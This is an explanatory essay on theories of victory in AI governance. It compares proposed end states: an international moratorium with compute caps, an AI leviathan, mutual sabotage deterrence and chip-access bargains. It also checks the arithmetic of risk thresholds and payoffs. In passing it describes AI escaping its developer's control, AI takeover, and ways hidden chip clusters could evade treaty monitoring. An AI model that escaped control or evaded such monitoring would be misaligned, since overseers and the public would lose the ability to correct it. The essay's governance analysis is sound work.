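# Theories of victory in AI governance: the demand for one and the proposed end states

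## What is a theory of victory, and does AI governance need one?

A theory of victory describes what winning would consist of and states how and why a strategy would achieve it. The term comes from military strategy. Some researchers in AI governance, the field that studies and shapes the laws, institutions and norms under which people develop and use artificial intelligence, have borrowed the term and think their own field lacks such a theory. They want a description of a world lastingly safe from an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future) and a credible route to that world. Victory here means removing the danger, and getting ahead of a rival country or company counts only so far as it helps to do that.

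In much of the work on AI governance, researchers start with ways AI could go badly wrong, such as a loss of control over a powerful system or its misuse by terrorists, and look for measures against each. People who ask for a theory of victory want to know what outcome those measures should together achieve.

### The military idea

In 1979 the strategist Colin Gray complained that the United States and its NATO allies had no theory of victory for nuclear war. Gray argued that a government with no picture of how a war should end has no grounds for choosing how to use its nuclear weapons or what forces to build. Suggesting that anyone could win such a war was nearly taboo, and the phrase "theory of victory" has been associated with that suggestion ever since.

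In *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (2020), Brad Roberts, who held the Pentagon's post for nuclear and missile defence policy from 2009 to 2013, set out to rescue the concept of a theory of victory. He starts from the way war colleges teach strategy, as lining up ends (the outcomes a government wants), ways (courses of action) and means (the tools for carrying them out). A planner can do this without explaining why the actions should produce the outcome. Roberts calls that explanation, the causal logic linking actions to outcomes, a theory of victory. While it stays unstated, nobody can test it, and it may turn out to be a slogan such as "peace through strength" or a hope about how the enemy will behave. Once planners write it down, they can challenge it in wargames and show it to outside critics.

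His main example is the theory he attributes to Russia and China, which is to seize some territory quickly, make any attempt to win it back look ruinous, split the United States from its allies, and, if all that fails, threaten a limited strike on the American homeland. Much of this theory rests on the claim that Russia and China would have more at stake than the United States in a war on their own borders, so the Americans would give way first. A list of the military moves would omit that claim, even though it is the part American planners most need to refute.

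Some defence planners consider the concept redundant because any decent strategy already contains such reasoning. Roberts replies that strategies should contain it but often don't. He cites a bipartisan US commission that reported in 2018 that Pentagon leaders had trouble explaining how the military would defeat a major power if deterrence failed.

Other critics accept the concept but object to the word "victory". They argue that nuclear war has no winners, that playing to win encourages escalation and leads to a bad peace, and that political leaders rarely define victory clearly enough for anyone to act on. Several prefer "theory of success". Roberts concedes that nobody could meaningfully win an all-out nuclear war. He keeps the word because he thinks Russia and China treat the conflict as zero-sum, and that the United States therefore has to defeat their confidence in their own plans.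 He turns the remaining objections into requirements for a theory of victory, such as that it must cover the peace that follows the war and protect whatever interests the two enemies share.

The argument for spelling out the causal logic also applies to AI, but the argument for the word "victory" mostly doesn't, because it depends on a zero-sum opponent. Roberts allows that "theory of success" may suit conflicts short of war, where there is no decisive battle. AI governance looks much more like those conflicts, though the field has kept the military term.

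### The move to AI

Writers on AI were describing good outcomes before they settled on a name for this. *What Success Looks Like*, a forum post by Hobbhahn and colleagues, sketched stories in which the arrival of transformative AI goes well. Transformative AI is AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In one story, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) proves easy. In another, the first transformative system happens to be benign. Elsewhere, alignment is hard, but people solve it together.

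*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary that Matthijs Maas wrote for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) in 2023, treats a theory of victory as one of four parts of what Maas calls a "strategic approach". The other three are assumptions about the technology and its governance, a reading of history that supplies analogies, and intermediate goals that suggest what to do now. The review sorts and compares terms but proposes no end states, meaning lasting conditions for a strategy to aim at.

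In a 2024 post, the research group Convergence Analysis argued that the goal of AI governance should be existential security, a condition in which the risk of an existential catastrophe is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. It also argued that everyone working in the field should state their theory of victory, publicly where appropriate, by saying which end state (or "endgame", in the post's term) they favour and how they expect to reach it.

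The post gives two practical reasons, one of which is clarity, and illustrates it with chess. Beginners keep falling into opening traps, and many do better by learning one standard arrangement of their pieces than by memorising a defence to each trap. Similarly, it might be easier to work toward one safe world than to fend off several disasters. That may well be true, but the chess example does little to show it, because players have tested the standard openings in many games, whereas nobody has ever tried out an arrangement for AI.

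Coherence between actors is the better reason to want a theory of victory. A measure against one threat can undermine a measure against another, and organisations may be pursuing incompatible end states without noticing. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues give an example in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Increasing the American lead over China in advanced AI looks less valuable, they observe, to people whose plan depends on an international balance of power. Two groups equally worried about AI could therefore lobby against each other on that question, though they would at least know why if both had written down their theories of victory.

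### The tests

Convergence Analysis sets separate tests for the end state and for the strategy. An end state must be secure and preserve optionality, meaning humanity's continued ability to choose among different futures and to correct mistakes. A perfectly safe dictatorship does not preserve optionality, and neither does a safe but mediocre world that nobody can change any more. The post allows for a "long reflection", a period in which people work out what relationship with AI they want before they settle it permanently.

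Nuclear deterrence shows how demanding the security test is. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, probably in part because of mutual assured destruction, the threat that any attacker would be destroyed in retaliation. Convergence Analysis still judges that deterrence fails the test, because it works only if the leaders of nuclear powers behave more or less rationally.

A strategy must be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to voluntarily stop at once. It must also be prescriptive, meaning it has to give people something to do. *What Success Looks Like* includes a story in which the first system happens to be benign. That story may come true, but it isn't prescriptive because it depends on luck.

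Finally, the whole theory should be robust, meaning it should hold up across every plausible scenario. A scenario is a combination of facts that nobody yet knows, such as how soon transformative AI arrives, how fast it then improves and how hard alignment turns out to be. According to the post, a single end state with a single strategy is unlikely to pass this test, and a robust theory would probably be a set of conditionals that specify which end state to pursue in each scenario. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* supports this view. It favours cooperative development where there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. A bid for strategic advantage becomes more favourable when time is shorter or alignment is moderately hard, especially if international cooperation looks unlikely. A global moratorium may become necessary where alignment is very hard or time is extremely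 short, although the analysis rates it the least viable strategy.

The post does not mention that conditional plans help only if somebody finds out in time which condition holds. The difficulty of alignment may become clear only after the decisive choices have been made. Conditional plans also lose some of the clarity of the chess analogy, since a plan with many branches no longer describes a single arrangement of pieces.

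AI is one existential danger among several, and advanced AI might help against others, such as pandemics or nuclear war. If two theories of victory reduced AI risk equally, Convergence Analysis would therefore prefer the one that brings the benefits of advanced AI sooner.

The post applies these tests to three candidates and does not choose between them. The first is a moratorium, an international ban on developing AI beyond a stated threshold. The second is an AI leviathan, a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency using one, with the power to enforce limits on everyone else's AI. The third is defensive acceleration, which means speeding up protective technologies so that they stay ahead of offensive ones. Nonproliferation, which would keep dangerous AI models and the chips behind them from actors who would misuse them, is not one of the three.

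### How low does the risk have to go?

The idea of an end state will sound wrong to many people who manage risks for a living. Aviation regulators, for example, keep working to make flying safer, and the risk never reaches zero. Convergence Analysis replies that existential risk is different because humanity gets no second try, and if the risk stays above a negligible level, a catastrophe is all but certain given enough time.

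The arithmetic supports part of this. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is a constant *p*, the chance of avoiding one for *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, over a century and more than 99% over five centuries.

Now suppose that the risk starts at the same 1% but halves every year. The yearly risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on add up to 2%, so the total chance of catastrophe over all future time is just under 2%. The risk never reaches zero, and people may have to keep working to reduce it, but humanity very probably survives. So the reply works against risk management that holds the danger steady, but not against risk management that keeps shrinking it fast enough. A world that reliably did the latter could reasonably count as an end state itself.

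The post's own example of a security threshold, an "expected time to failure" of several hundreds or thousands of years, fares worse. With a constant yearly risk *p*, the expected time to failure is 1/*p*, so an expected 500 years corresponds to a risk of 0.2% a year. The chance of catastrophe within a century is then 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%, which hardly anyone would call negligible.

| Yearly risk | Expected time to failure | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years |
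|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 100 years | 63% |
| Constant 0.2% | 500 years | 18% |
| Constant 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10% |
| Constant 0.02% | 5,000 years | 2% |
| Constant 0.01% | 10,000 years | 1% |
| 1% at first, halving each year | Infinite | 2% |

To bring the risk down to 1% a century, a steady state would need an expected time to failure of around 10,000 years. In the last row, the expected time is infinite because failure most likely never comes, yet the first year is exactly as dangerous as a year in the top row. Expected time is therefore a poor measure of safety, and a better test would limit the total risk over the whole period that people care about. The post offers its figure only as an example, and the idea of a security test still holds. But an end state that merely keeps AI risk low would have to keep it much lower than "several hundreds of years" implies.

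### Can anyone plan for a war nobody has fought?

Generals learn what wins wars by studying past wars, including lost ones. Nobody has yet lived through the arrival of transformative AI, so a sceptic may say that a theory of victory for it has no past cases to draw on and is guesswork.

If that were decisive, it would count against Gray and Roberts too. No two nuclear powers have fought the kind of war they write about, so strategists have had to reason from wargames, rivals' publications and earlier conflicts of other kinds. Convergence Analysis also takes its precedent from the nuclear era. After 1945, scientists and public figures argued over how to end the nuclear danger, and some of their proposals, including an agreed halt and a monopoly enforced by one power, closely resemble current proposals for AI.

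The nuclear precedent may not carry over fully to AI. A nuclear weapon has one use, while transformative AI would help with nearly everything, so it is harder to argue for giving AI up. Thieves can copy a trained model but not a warhead. Many researchers also fear that a superintelligent system could escape its owner's control and pursue its own goals, which a bomb can't do. The lack of a close precedent is a good reason to hold any theory of victory tentatively and test it hard, but not to leave it unstated, because people who work without one also rely on guesses.

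### Is it too early to choose?

Another objection is that, although end states matter, nobody knows enough yet to pick one. Winter and Bullock (2026) base a whole strategy on this view in *Radical Optionality*. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, where Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow.

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions. Transformative AI may well arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how society could best capture its benefits and limit its risks. A technology with such military uses will eventually need some government oversight. The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build. If all four hold, strict rules written today will probably be poorly targeted, but a government that waits for certainty will have to improvise in a crisis. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and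 build the capacity to regulate well later.

Most of their measures gather information or keep rules flexible. AI companies would report to government on their most advanced models and publish their safety policies, and auditors would check whether the companies follow those policies. The law would protect employees who warn officials of a serious danger, even if nobody has broken the law. Some rules would take effect only after a specified trigger. Regulators, not legislatures, would define which models the rules cover, because statutes become outdated. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind a leading system.

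"Radical" refers to the budget. Since the stakes rival those of the industrial revolution, Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation, even on a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. That follows only if the measure does no harm when it fails. They exclude measures that would slow innovation. They also acknowledge the worry about giving unaccountable agencies so much authority, and suggest narrow mandates and political oversight to address it. That worry deserves more weight, because the capacity to control AI also equips a state to abuse it.

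Unlike a theory of victory, radical optionality offers a strategy for staying ready without specifying an end state. It aims to preserve the options of democratic governments during the transition, which is narrower than the optionality Convergence Analysis wants an end state to preserve. Still, the two positions overlap. Convergence Analysis says that where no theory of victory is clearly best, people should prefer measures that serve several of them, such as growing AI governance organisations.

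They disagree about how much is lost by waiting. Winter and Bullock think little is, but some end states are easier to reach early than late. A ban that restricts computing power, for example, works only if dangerous AI needs a lot of it. Winter and Bullock's own remarks about DeepSeek, and about the growing abilities of models trained with little computing power, suggest that this may not remain true. Some options may therefore disappear while governments prepare. That would trouble Winter and Bullock less than most, because they consider a ban on frontier AI development bad policy. Someone who thinks a ban may prove necessary would need to act on some options now to keep them all open.

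Delaney and colleagues examined how much people can do without choosing a single theory of victory. They set out nine "strategic visions", high-level views of how the world might get safely through the transition to powerful AI, and used their own judgement to rate each on its feasibility and its effect on three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war brought on by competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a unit in an online course, describes the nine as a map with two axes, from private to government control and from centralised to distributed development. Delaney and colleagues then asked which policies make sense under which visions. They concluded that some are useful under almost all of them, and their leading example is better cybersecurity at AI companies. Better security probably helps so widely because few plans would survive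 the theft of the most dangerous models.

*AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, did something similar for Europe and identified twenty policy options that perform well in all five of its scenarios for the future of AI. CFG varied what might happen to Europe, while Delaney and colleagues varied what people might be trying to bring about. A policy can therefore perform well in all five CFG scenarios and still divide people who want different end states.

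A government can begin with cybersecurity, reporting rules and trained staff before anyone has settled on an end state, and a theory of victory adds little to those decisions. It matters for the choices on which the nine visions disagree, such as whether the United States should try to widen its lead over China. It is hard to see how a government could decide that without some idea of the world it is trying to reach. Gray raised much the same problem about nuclear forces in 1979. Delaney and colleagues trace the disagreement to facts that nobody yet knows, including how fast AI will progress and how far it will change the balance between states. More evidence would narrow the choice, but until it arrives, any decision about the American lead favours some end states over others, whether or not the decision-makers have said which.

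## Could an agreed halt or a single enforcer end the danger?

Two of the proposed end states have opposite implications for what the United States should do with its lead over China. Supporters of a moratorium would value a lead mainly for the time it gives to negotiate the ban. A country hoping to become an AI leviathan, which enforces limits on everyone else, would want the largest lead it could get.

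### What would a moratorium ban?

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. Under his terms, which Convergence Analysis quotes, governments would shut down the big clusters of chips that train AI, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. Armies would not be exempt, and governments would have to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, even at the risk of war.

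In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes stopping before anyone builds general-purpose AI that rivals or exceeds human experts. He argues that weaker systems can deliver nearly all the benefits people want. Humanity could still build the stronger systems later, after judging them safe, but once it has built them it probably can't go back.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has since drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would limit training compute, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24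 FLOP, so the ban would prevent anyone from training another model like it, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

A second rule would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen running at half their peak would need about four years to reach the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP. They would reach the lower limit of 10^22 in about two weeks, so the rule does little to expose runs just above it. The rule works well against runs above the upper limit, unless somebody learns to train one model across many small clusters. A hundred hidden clusters of sixteen chips,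 working together with no loss of efficiency, could then finish a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem because they reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. If that amount halved every year, after ten years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had once taken 10^27. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) or that would make cheating harder to detect. Verifying compliance with these restrictions is much harder than counting chips. They suggest interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

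The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which could admit other powers. Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips by tracking supply chains and electricity use. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and as a last resort the coalition would disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might buy six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

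### An off switch first

Hardly any government currently wants such a treaty, so the same team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), proposes a more modest first step. Governments would build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to monitor AI development and stop it worldwide. Using it would be a "Halt". People who disagree about the danger could still agree to build the switch, since it would also help against terrorism and other misuse of AI.

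A Halt could have three stages. Governments might first have to deal with an emergency, such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control. A pause of months or years would follow, and the United States could begin it alone if its lead were large enough. The final stage would be a global moratorium lasting years, decades or centuries. Narrow AI systems for biology and medicine could continue throughout, and the list of permitted work would grow as understanding improved. A single international project, on the model of the physics laboratory CERN, might carefully develop more advanced systems.

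The Halt would end when humanity had "justified confidence" that further development would not cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher admit that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap to that point. Two governments could also disagree about whether the same safety research met this condition, and whichever expected to gain from restarting would find the research more convincing. A fixed date avoids this dispute but can arrive before the safety research is ready. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 forecast of AI catastrophe, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

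Barnett and Scher compare the Halt with three other scenarios. In a US National Project, the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI everywhere. Light-Touch continues roughly the present arrangement, with companies in charge. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back because rivals threaten to wreck their projects. They rate the four as follows.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
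|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They reject the National Project because it requires the United States to stay ahead, avoid a war and control a superintelligence built in a hurry. MIRI's *Summary* of April 2026 argues that even an American victory wouldn't last, because the AI systems would end up with the power. Light-Touch leaves companies racing one another with too little security to keep foreign governments from stealing their models. It also lets dangerous models spread to the public, and the team doubts that defensive technology could make up for that. Threat of Sabotage works only while rivals can see each other's projects and sabotage them in time, and doing so could start a war.

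Most of these ratings follow from the team's belief that loss of control is the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. A reader who thinks alignment is fairly easy would rate the National Project and Light-Touch much less harshly. The three "low" ratings for the Halt apply only if it holds, not if it collapses halfway, and its critics mainly doubt that it would hold.

### Would anyone keep to it?

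The usual objection to an agreed halt is that each country would cheat for fear of the other. This treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that AI development is a different kind of game.

The argument starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If so, a rival would see the American project as a mortal threat and have reason to attack it before completion, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. An AI that could overpower a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. If it stayed under control,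 the few people in charge of it could overthrow the democracy they had built it to protect.

If racing is that dangerous, each country prefers that nobody build superintelligence and races only because it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Two numbers in their printed payoff table seem to be swapped, because the table makes holding back the best choice even against a rival that races, which contradicts their text. With those numbers switched, the payoffs to one country are:

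| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the country believes its rival will hold back with probability *x*. Holding back is then worth 10*x* on average, while racing is worth 2*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + *x*. Holding back is better whenever *x* exceeds 1/9, about 11%, so Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

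The result depends heavily on the 0 assigned to a country that holds back while its rival races. If that country would end up at the rival's mercy, −20 may be a fairer figure, and then *x* has to exceed 21/29, about 72%. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a mutual race is nearly as disastrous as losing one. Changing its payoff from 1 to −19 brings the required confidence back down to 11%. So the argument depends on whether losing the race is much worse than both sides racing, and governments that are already racing probably think it is.

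An agreed halt also requires that cheating be detectable. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Coe and Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare largely because inspections thorough enough to catch cheats also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, since a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and would look different from ordinary civilian AI. The second claim is doubtful, because the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell general-purpose models to the public and can use similar chips for both. Scher and colleagues propose stationing inspectors at the data centres to tell training from ordinary use, until engineers can build tamper-resistant checks into the chips.

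Barnett and Scher cite the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Biological Weapons Convention as encouraging precedents. They concede that AI will be far more useful than those chemicals or weapons, right up to the point where progress has to stop. The convention is also a mixed precedent, because it has no routine inspections and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme in breach of it. Compliance with an AI treaty could at least be checked by counting chips, which come from factories that few countries know how to build.

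### What would a halt cost, and could it last?

Even a successful halt would mean losing, or at least postponing, the benefits that only advanced AI can provide. Aguirre thinks very little would be lost. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would sacrifice real benefits, impose costs on industry and surrender the American lead, but argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would outweigh these losses. Their argument is persuasive for anyone who accepts the 10% figure and believes that a halt would remove most of that risk, but less so for someone who expects AI to save many lives soon and thinks the risk is far lower.

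A halt would also concentrate power over computing in a few governments, which could abuse it. Barnett and Scher rate this danger as medium. They argue that a treaty binding all its members equally would be safer than control by whichever country won a race.

The longer a moratorium has to last, the more likely it is to collapse at some point. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 45% chance of collapsing within thirty years (1 − 0.98^30). Barnett and Scher say that it would have to survive changes of government better than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States abandoned after three years. Supporters can reply that the moratorium only has to last until researchers learn to control advanced AI, and that thirty years of research would be valuable even if the moratorium then collapsed. But the collapse could be abrupt, and if chips had kept improving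 while research on frontier AI stood still, developers who resumed work could advance very quickly. A gradual, controlled restart would reduce this danger, but countries couldn't use a collapsed treaty to manage one.

The 2024 analysis rated a moratorium the least viable strategy and the one advocates are least likely to persuade governments to adopt, but it also gives two reasons why one may be necessary. If alignment is very hard, AI development becomes a "suicide race" in which it makes no difference who wins. If timelines are extremely short, governments and researchers would have no chance to prepare without a moratorium. But a treaty takes time to negotiate, so the short timelines that make a moratorium most necessary also make it hardest to arrange. One suggested remedy is to agree in advance on what would trigger a moratorium, such as evidence that AI can fully replace human scientists.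 The analysis also warns that a failed moratorium could be worse than none if it slowed the most careful developers more than the others.

### How far away is a halt?

In 2026, several heads of AI companies began to talk about slowing down. In June, Anthropic floated a global mechanism to slow or pause development, provided that all the leading companies took part and could prove it (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. In July, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that a security breach had forced his company to pause training, and that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

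In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) advocates pacing AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great and that people can build AI safely. In the same essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces his reasons, which were to improve alignment and better protect the model against theft. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

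The delay hurts a company in a close race but barely postpones dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so most of the work that leads to better models goes on.

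Rules that interrupt the research would do more. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. The project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If it did so throughout the period of rapid progress, the median delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. The model behind these figures has wide uncertainty, but even the longest delay is only months, while MIRI's team thinks that safety may take decades.

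Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks the American lead is far too short for a domestic slowdown to make AI safe.

Official US policy favors continued AI development over a halt. In late September 2026, the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The White House has taken steps toward a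 hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline might help in an emergency, but it would not limit training runs.

### Could one power enforce the limit?

If countries won't agree to stop, one of them might make the others stop. Bertrand Russell suggested this for nuclear weapons in a 1945 essay that Convergence Analysis quotes. Russell wanted an international authority to control all uranium and have the sole right to make atomic bombs. He thought the United States could bring this about by using its temporary monopoly on the bomb to force every country not closely allied with it to disarm. If this required one or two wars, he expected them to be short.

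Albert Einstein called such a policy "preventive war" and rejected it. He pointed out that no military leader believed the United States could make Russia surrender without a ground invasion of Europe and Asia. Even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and the Americans policing the Soviet Union for generations. Einstein preferred a federal world government that the Soviet bloc could join later, and Edward Teller, later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, at one point wanted something similar. The physicist Niels Bohr had tried to interest President Roosevelt in an understanding with the Soviet Union, but Winston Churchill opposed it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, which ended the chance of a monopoly.

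A lead in AI might be easier to use than the American nuclear monopoly was. A country with transformative AI could perhaps disarm its rivals without an invasion, or use superhuman diplomacy to talk them into an agreement. But Russell was writing about a weapon that already existed, whereas an AI leviathan still has to be built while rivals watch. Katzke and Futerman warn that rivals could attack first.

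In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an enforcement agency that several states might set up together. To hold rival powers to treaties on their vital security, the agency would have to be a "singleton", a single world authority that nobody could defy. Bostrom is more hopeful than most about controlling such an agency, because the states creating it might by then have superintelligent help. But somebody would already have had to build a superintelligence and keep it under control to provide that help, so the plan is circular for anyone who wants the agency in order to reach superintelligence safely.

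Samuel Hammond, who has written a series of essays on AI and the state, fears both a leviathan that keeps order through total surveillance and the collapse of states without one. He argues for a "bounded leviathan" that people can still control. Convergence Analysis warns that whatever lets people correct the leviathan also lets a malicious or foolish group weaken it or take it over. An enforcer that nobody can correct would be safe from such groups, but any mistake in its design would be permanent. This is the strongest reason to prefer a moratorium, which humanity can lift if it turns out to be a mistake.

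### Weighing one against the other

Convergence Analysis proposes that a leviathan isn't worth building if the chance that the first transformative AI pursues harmful goals (*p*) is greater than the chance that a moratorium succeeds without a leviathan (*q*).

The rule is wrong because it compares the leviathan's chance of being misaligned, *p*, with the moratorium's chance of success, *q*. It should compare the leviathan's chance of being well aligned, 1 − *p*, with *q*. If *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.3, the rule rejects the leviathan, even though it has a 60% chance of being well aligned and the moratorium has only a 30% chance of success. If *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.7, the rule allows the leviathan, even though its chance of being well aligned is only 40% and the moratorium's chance of success is 70%.

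That is only a starting point, because an aligned leviathan can still turn out badly. Suppose it has an 80% chance of taking control without a catastrophic war and, if it does, a 60% chance of not locking in a bad future. The leviathan's overall chance of success is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 29%, just below the moratorium's 30%. Nobody knows the true figures, but modest doubts about war and lock-in can reverse the result. A country racing to become the leviathan would also have less time for safety work, which would raise *p*.

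A failed moratorium may not end in disaster either, since it might delay dangerous AI for some years, until somebody builds it with better safety methods than exist now. If the chance of a good outcome after such a failure is *s*, then trying a moratorium first succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7*s*. This beats even the leviathan's original 60% if *s* is above about 43%. However, *s* could be low if the moratorium had mainly held back the most careful developers. The order also matters, because a country that has tried to dominate its rivals will struggle to win their trust for a treaty, and one that has spent years under a moratorium will probably have lost the lead that a leviathan requires.

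## Could dangerous AI be kept from spreading?

Under nonproliferation, a few states would have advanced AI and deny it to terrorists, criminals and hostile governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls the strictest version a "strategy of control", which would confine cutting-edge AI to a small group of American allies. A moratorium, by contrast, would keep the most advanced AI from everyone, and a leviathan would reserve it for one power.

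*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a version that allows for rival powers. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published it in March 2025.

### Barriers for rogue actors, threats for great powers

The strategy uses a series of barriers against rogue actors. Governments track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers, so that a terrorist group can't train a dangerous model. AI companies guard their models' weights, the trained parameters, so that the group can't steal a model. They also build in safeguards so that a customer can't get a model's help with a biological weapon.

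These barriers won't stop China, which can train its own models. For great powers, the strategy relies on mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, share Katzke and Futerman's fear that a rival with sole access to superintelligence could dominate everyone else. The most likely route to such dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and turn a small lead into an enormous one. But a recursion needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to damage. Rivals therefore have a reason and the means to sabotage the project, and a government that knows this should hesitate to begin.

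The sabotage would escalate from covert interference with training runs to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. States would agree on some of these steps in advance, discuss what they would not tolerate, and let each other verify what their data centres were doing.

The remaining part of the strategy is competitiveness. Each country would go on using AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces, and the United States would make more of its own chips, since it now depends heavily on Taiwan for them. The strategy differs greatly from a moratorium because countries would keep developing AI as long as nobody made a bid for dominance.

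Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations. They think the threat of sabotage could provide one, and give governments a reason to build the inspection systems a treaty would need. They reject a monopoly because trying to get one would provoke the attacks Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to prevent.

### Offering something in return

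Denial alone gives the excluded countries nothing. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain modelled on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI to common safety standards. The countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits, for example through cash or subsidised access to models and computing capacity. Members would also keep chips and the weights of high-risk models from non-members.

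The United States and its allies could offer this because they control most of the supply of AI chips. O'Keefe put their share of the supply chain's value at more than 90%, with the Taiwanese company TSMC making 90% of advanced AI chips. An international body would set standards and send inspectors, national governments would enforce the rules, and a country that broke them could lose access to chips.

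O'Keefe points out that if the benefits include chips or model weights, a country can collect them and then leave the agreement. Access to models hosted in somebody else's data centre is safer to share because the owner can switch it off, but that also makes it less valuable to a government that fears dependence. O'Keefe also leaves open whether China could join. If it couldn't, the agreement would not bind the country most able to undercut it.

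Some evidence suggests that access to AI can attract members. In January 2026, Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led diplomatic framework within 48 hours of each other. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) presents this as something decades of diplomacy had failed to achieve. But joining a framework is much easier for a country than submitting its AI industry to inspection.

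### The nuclear record

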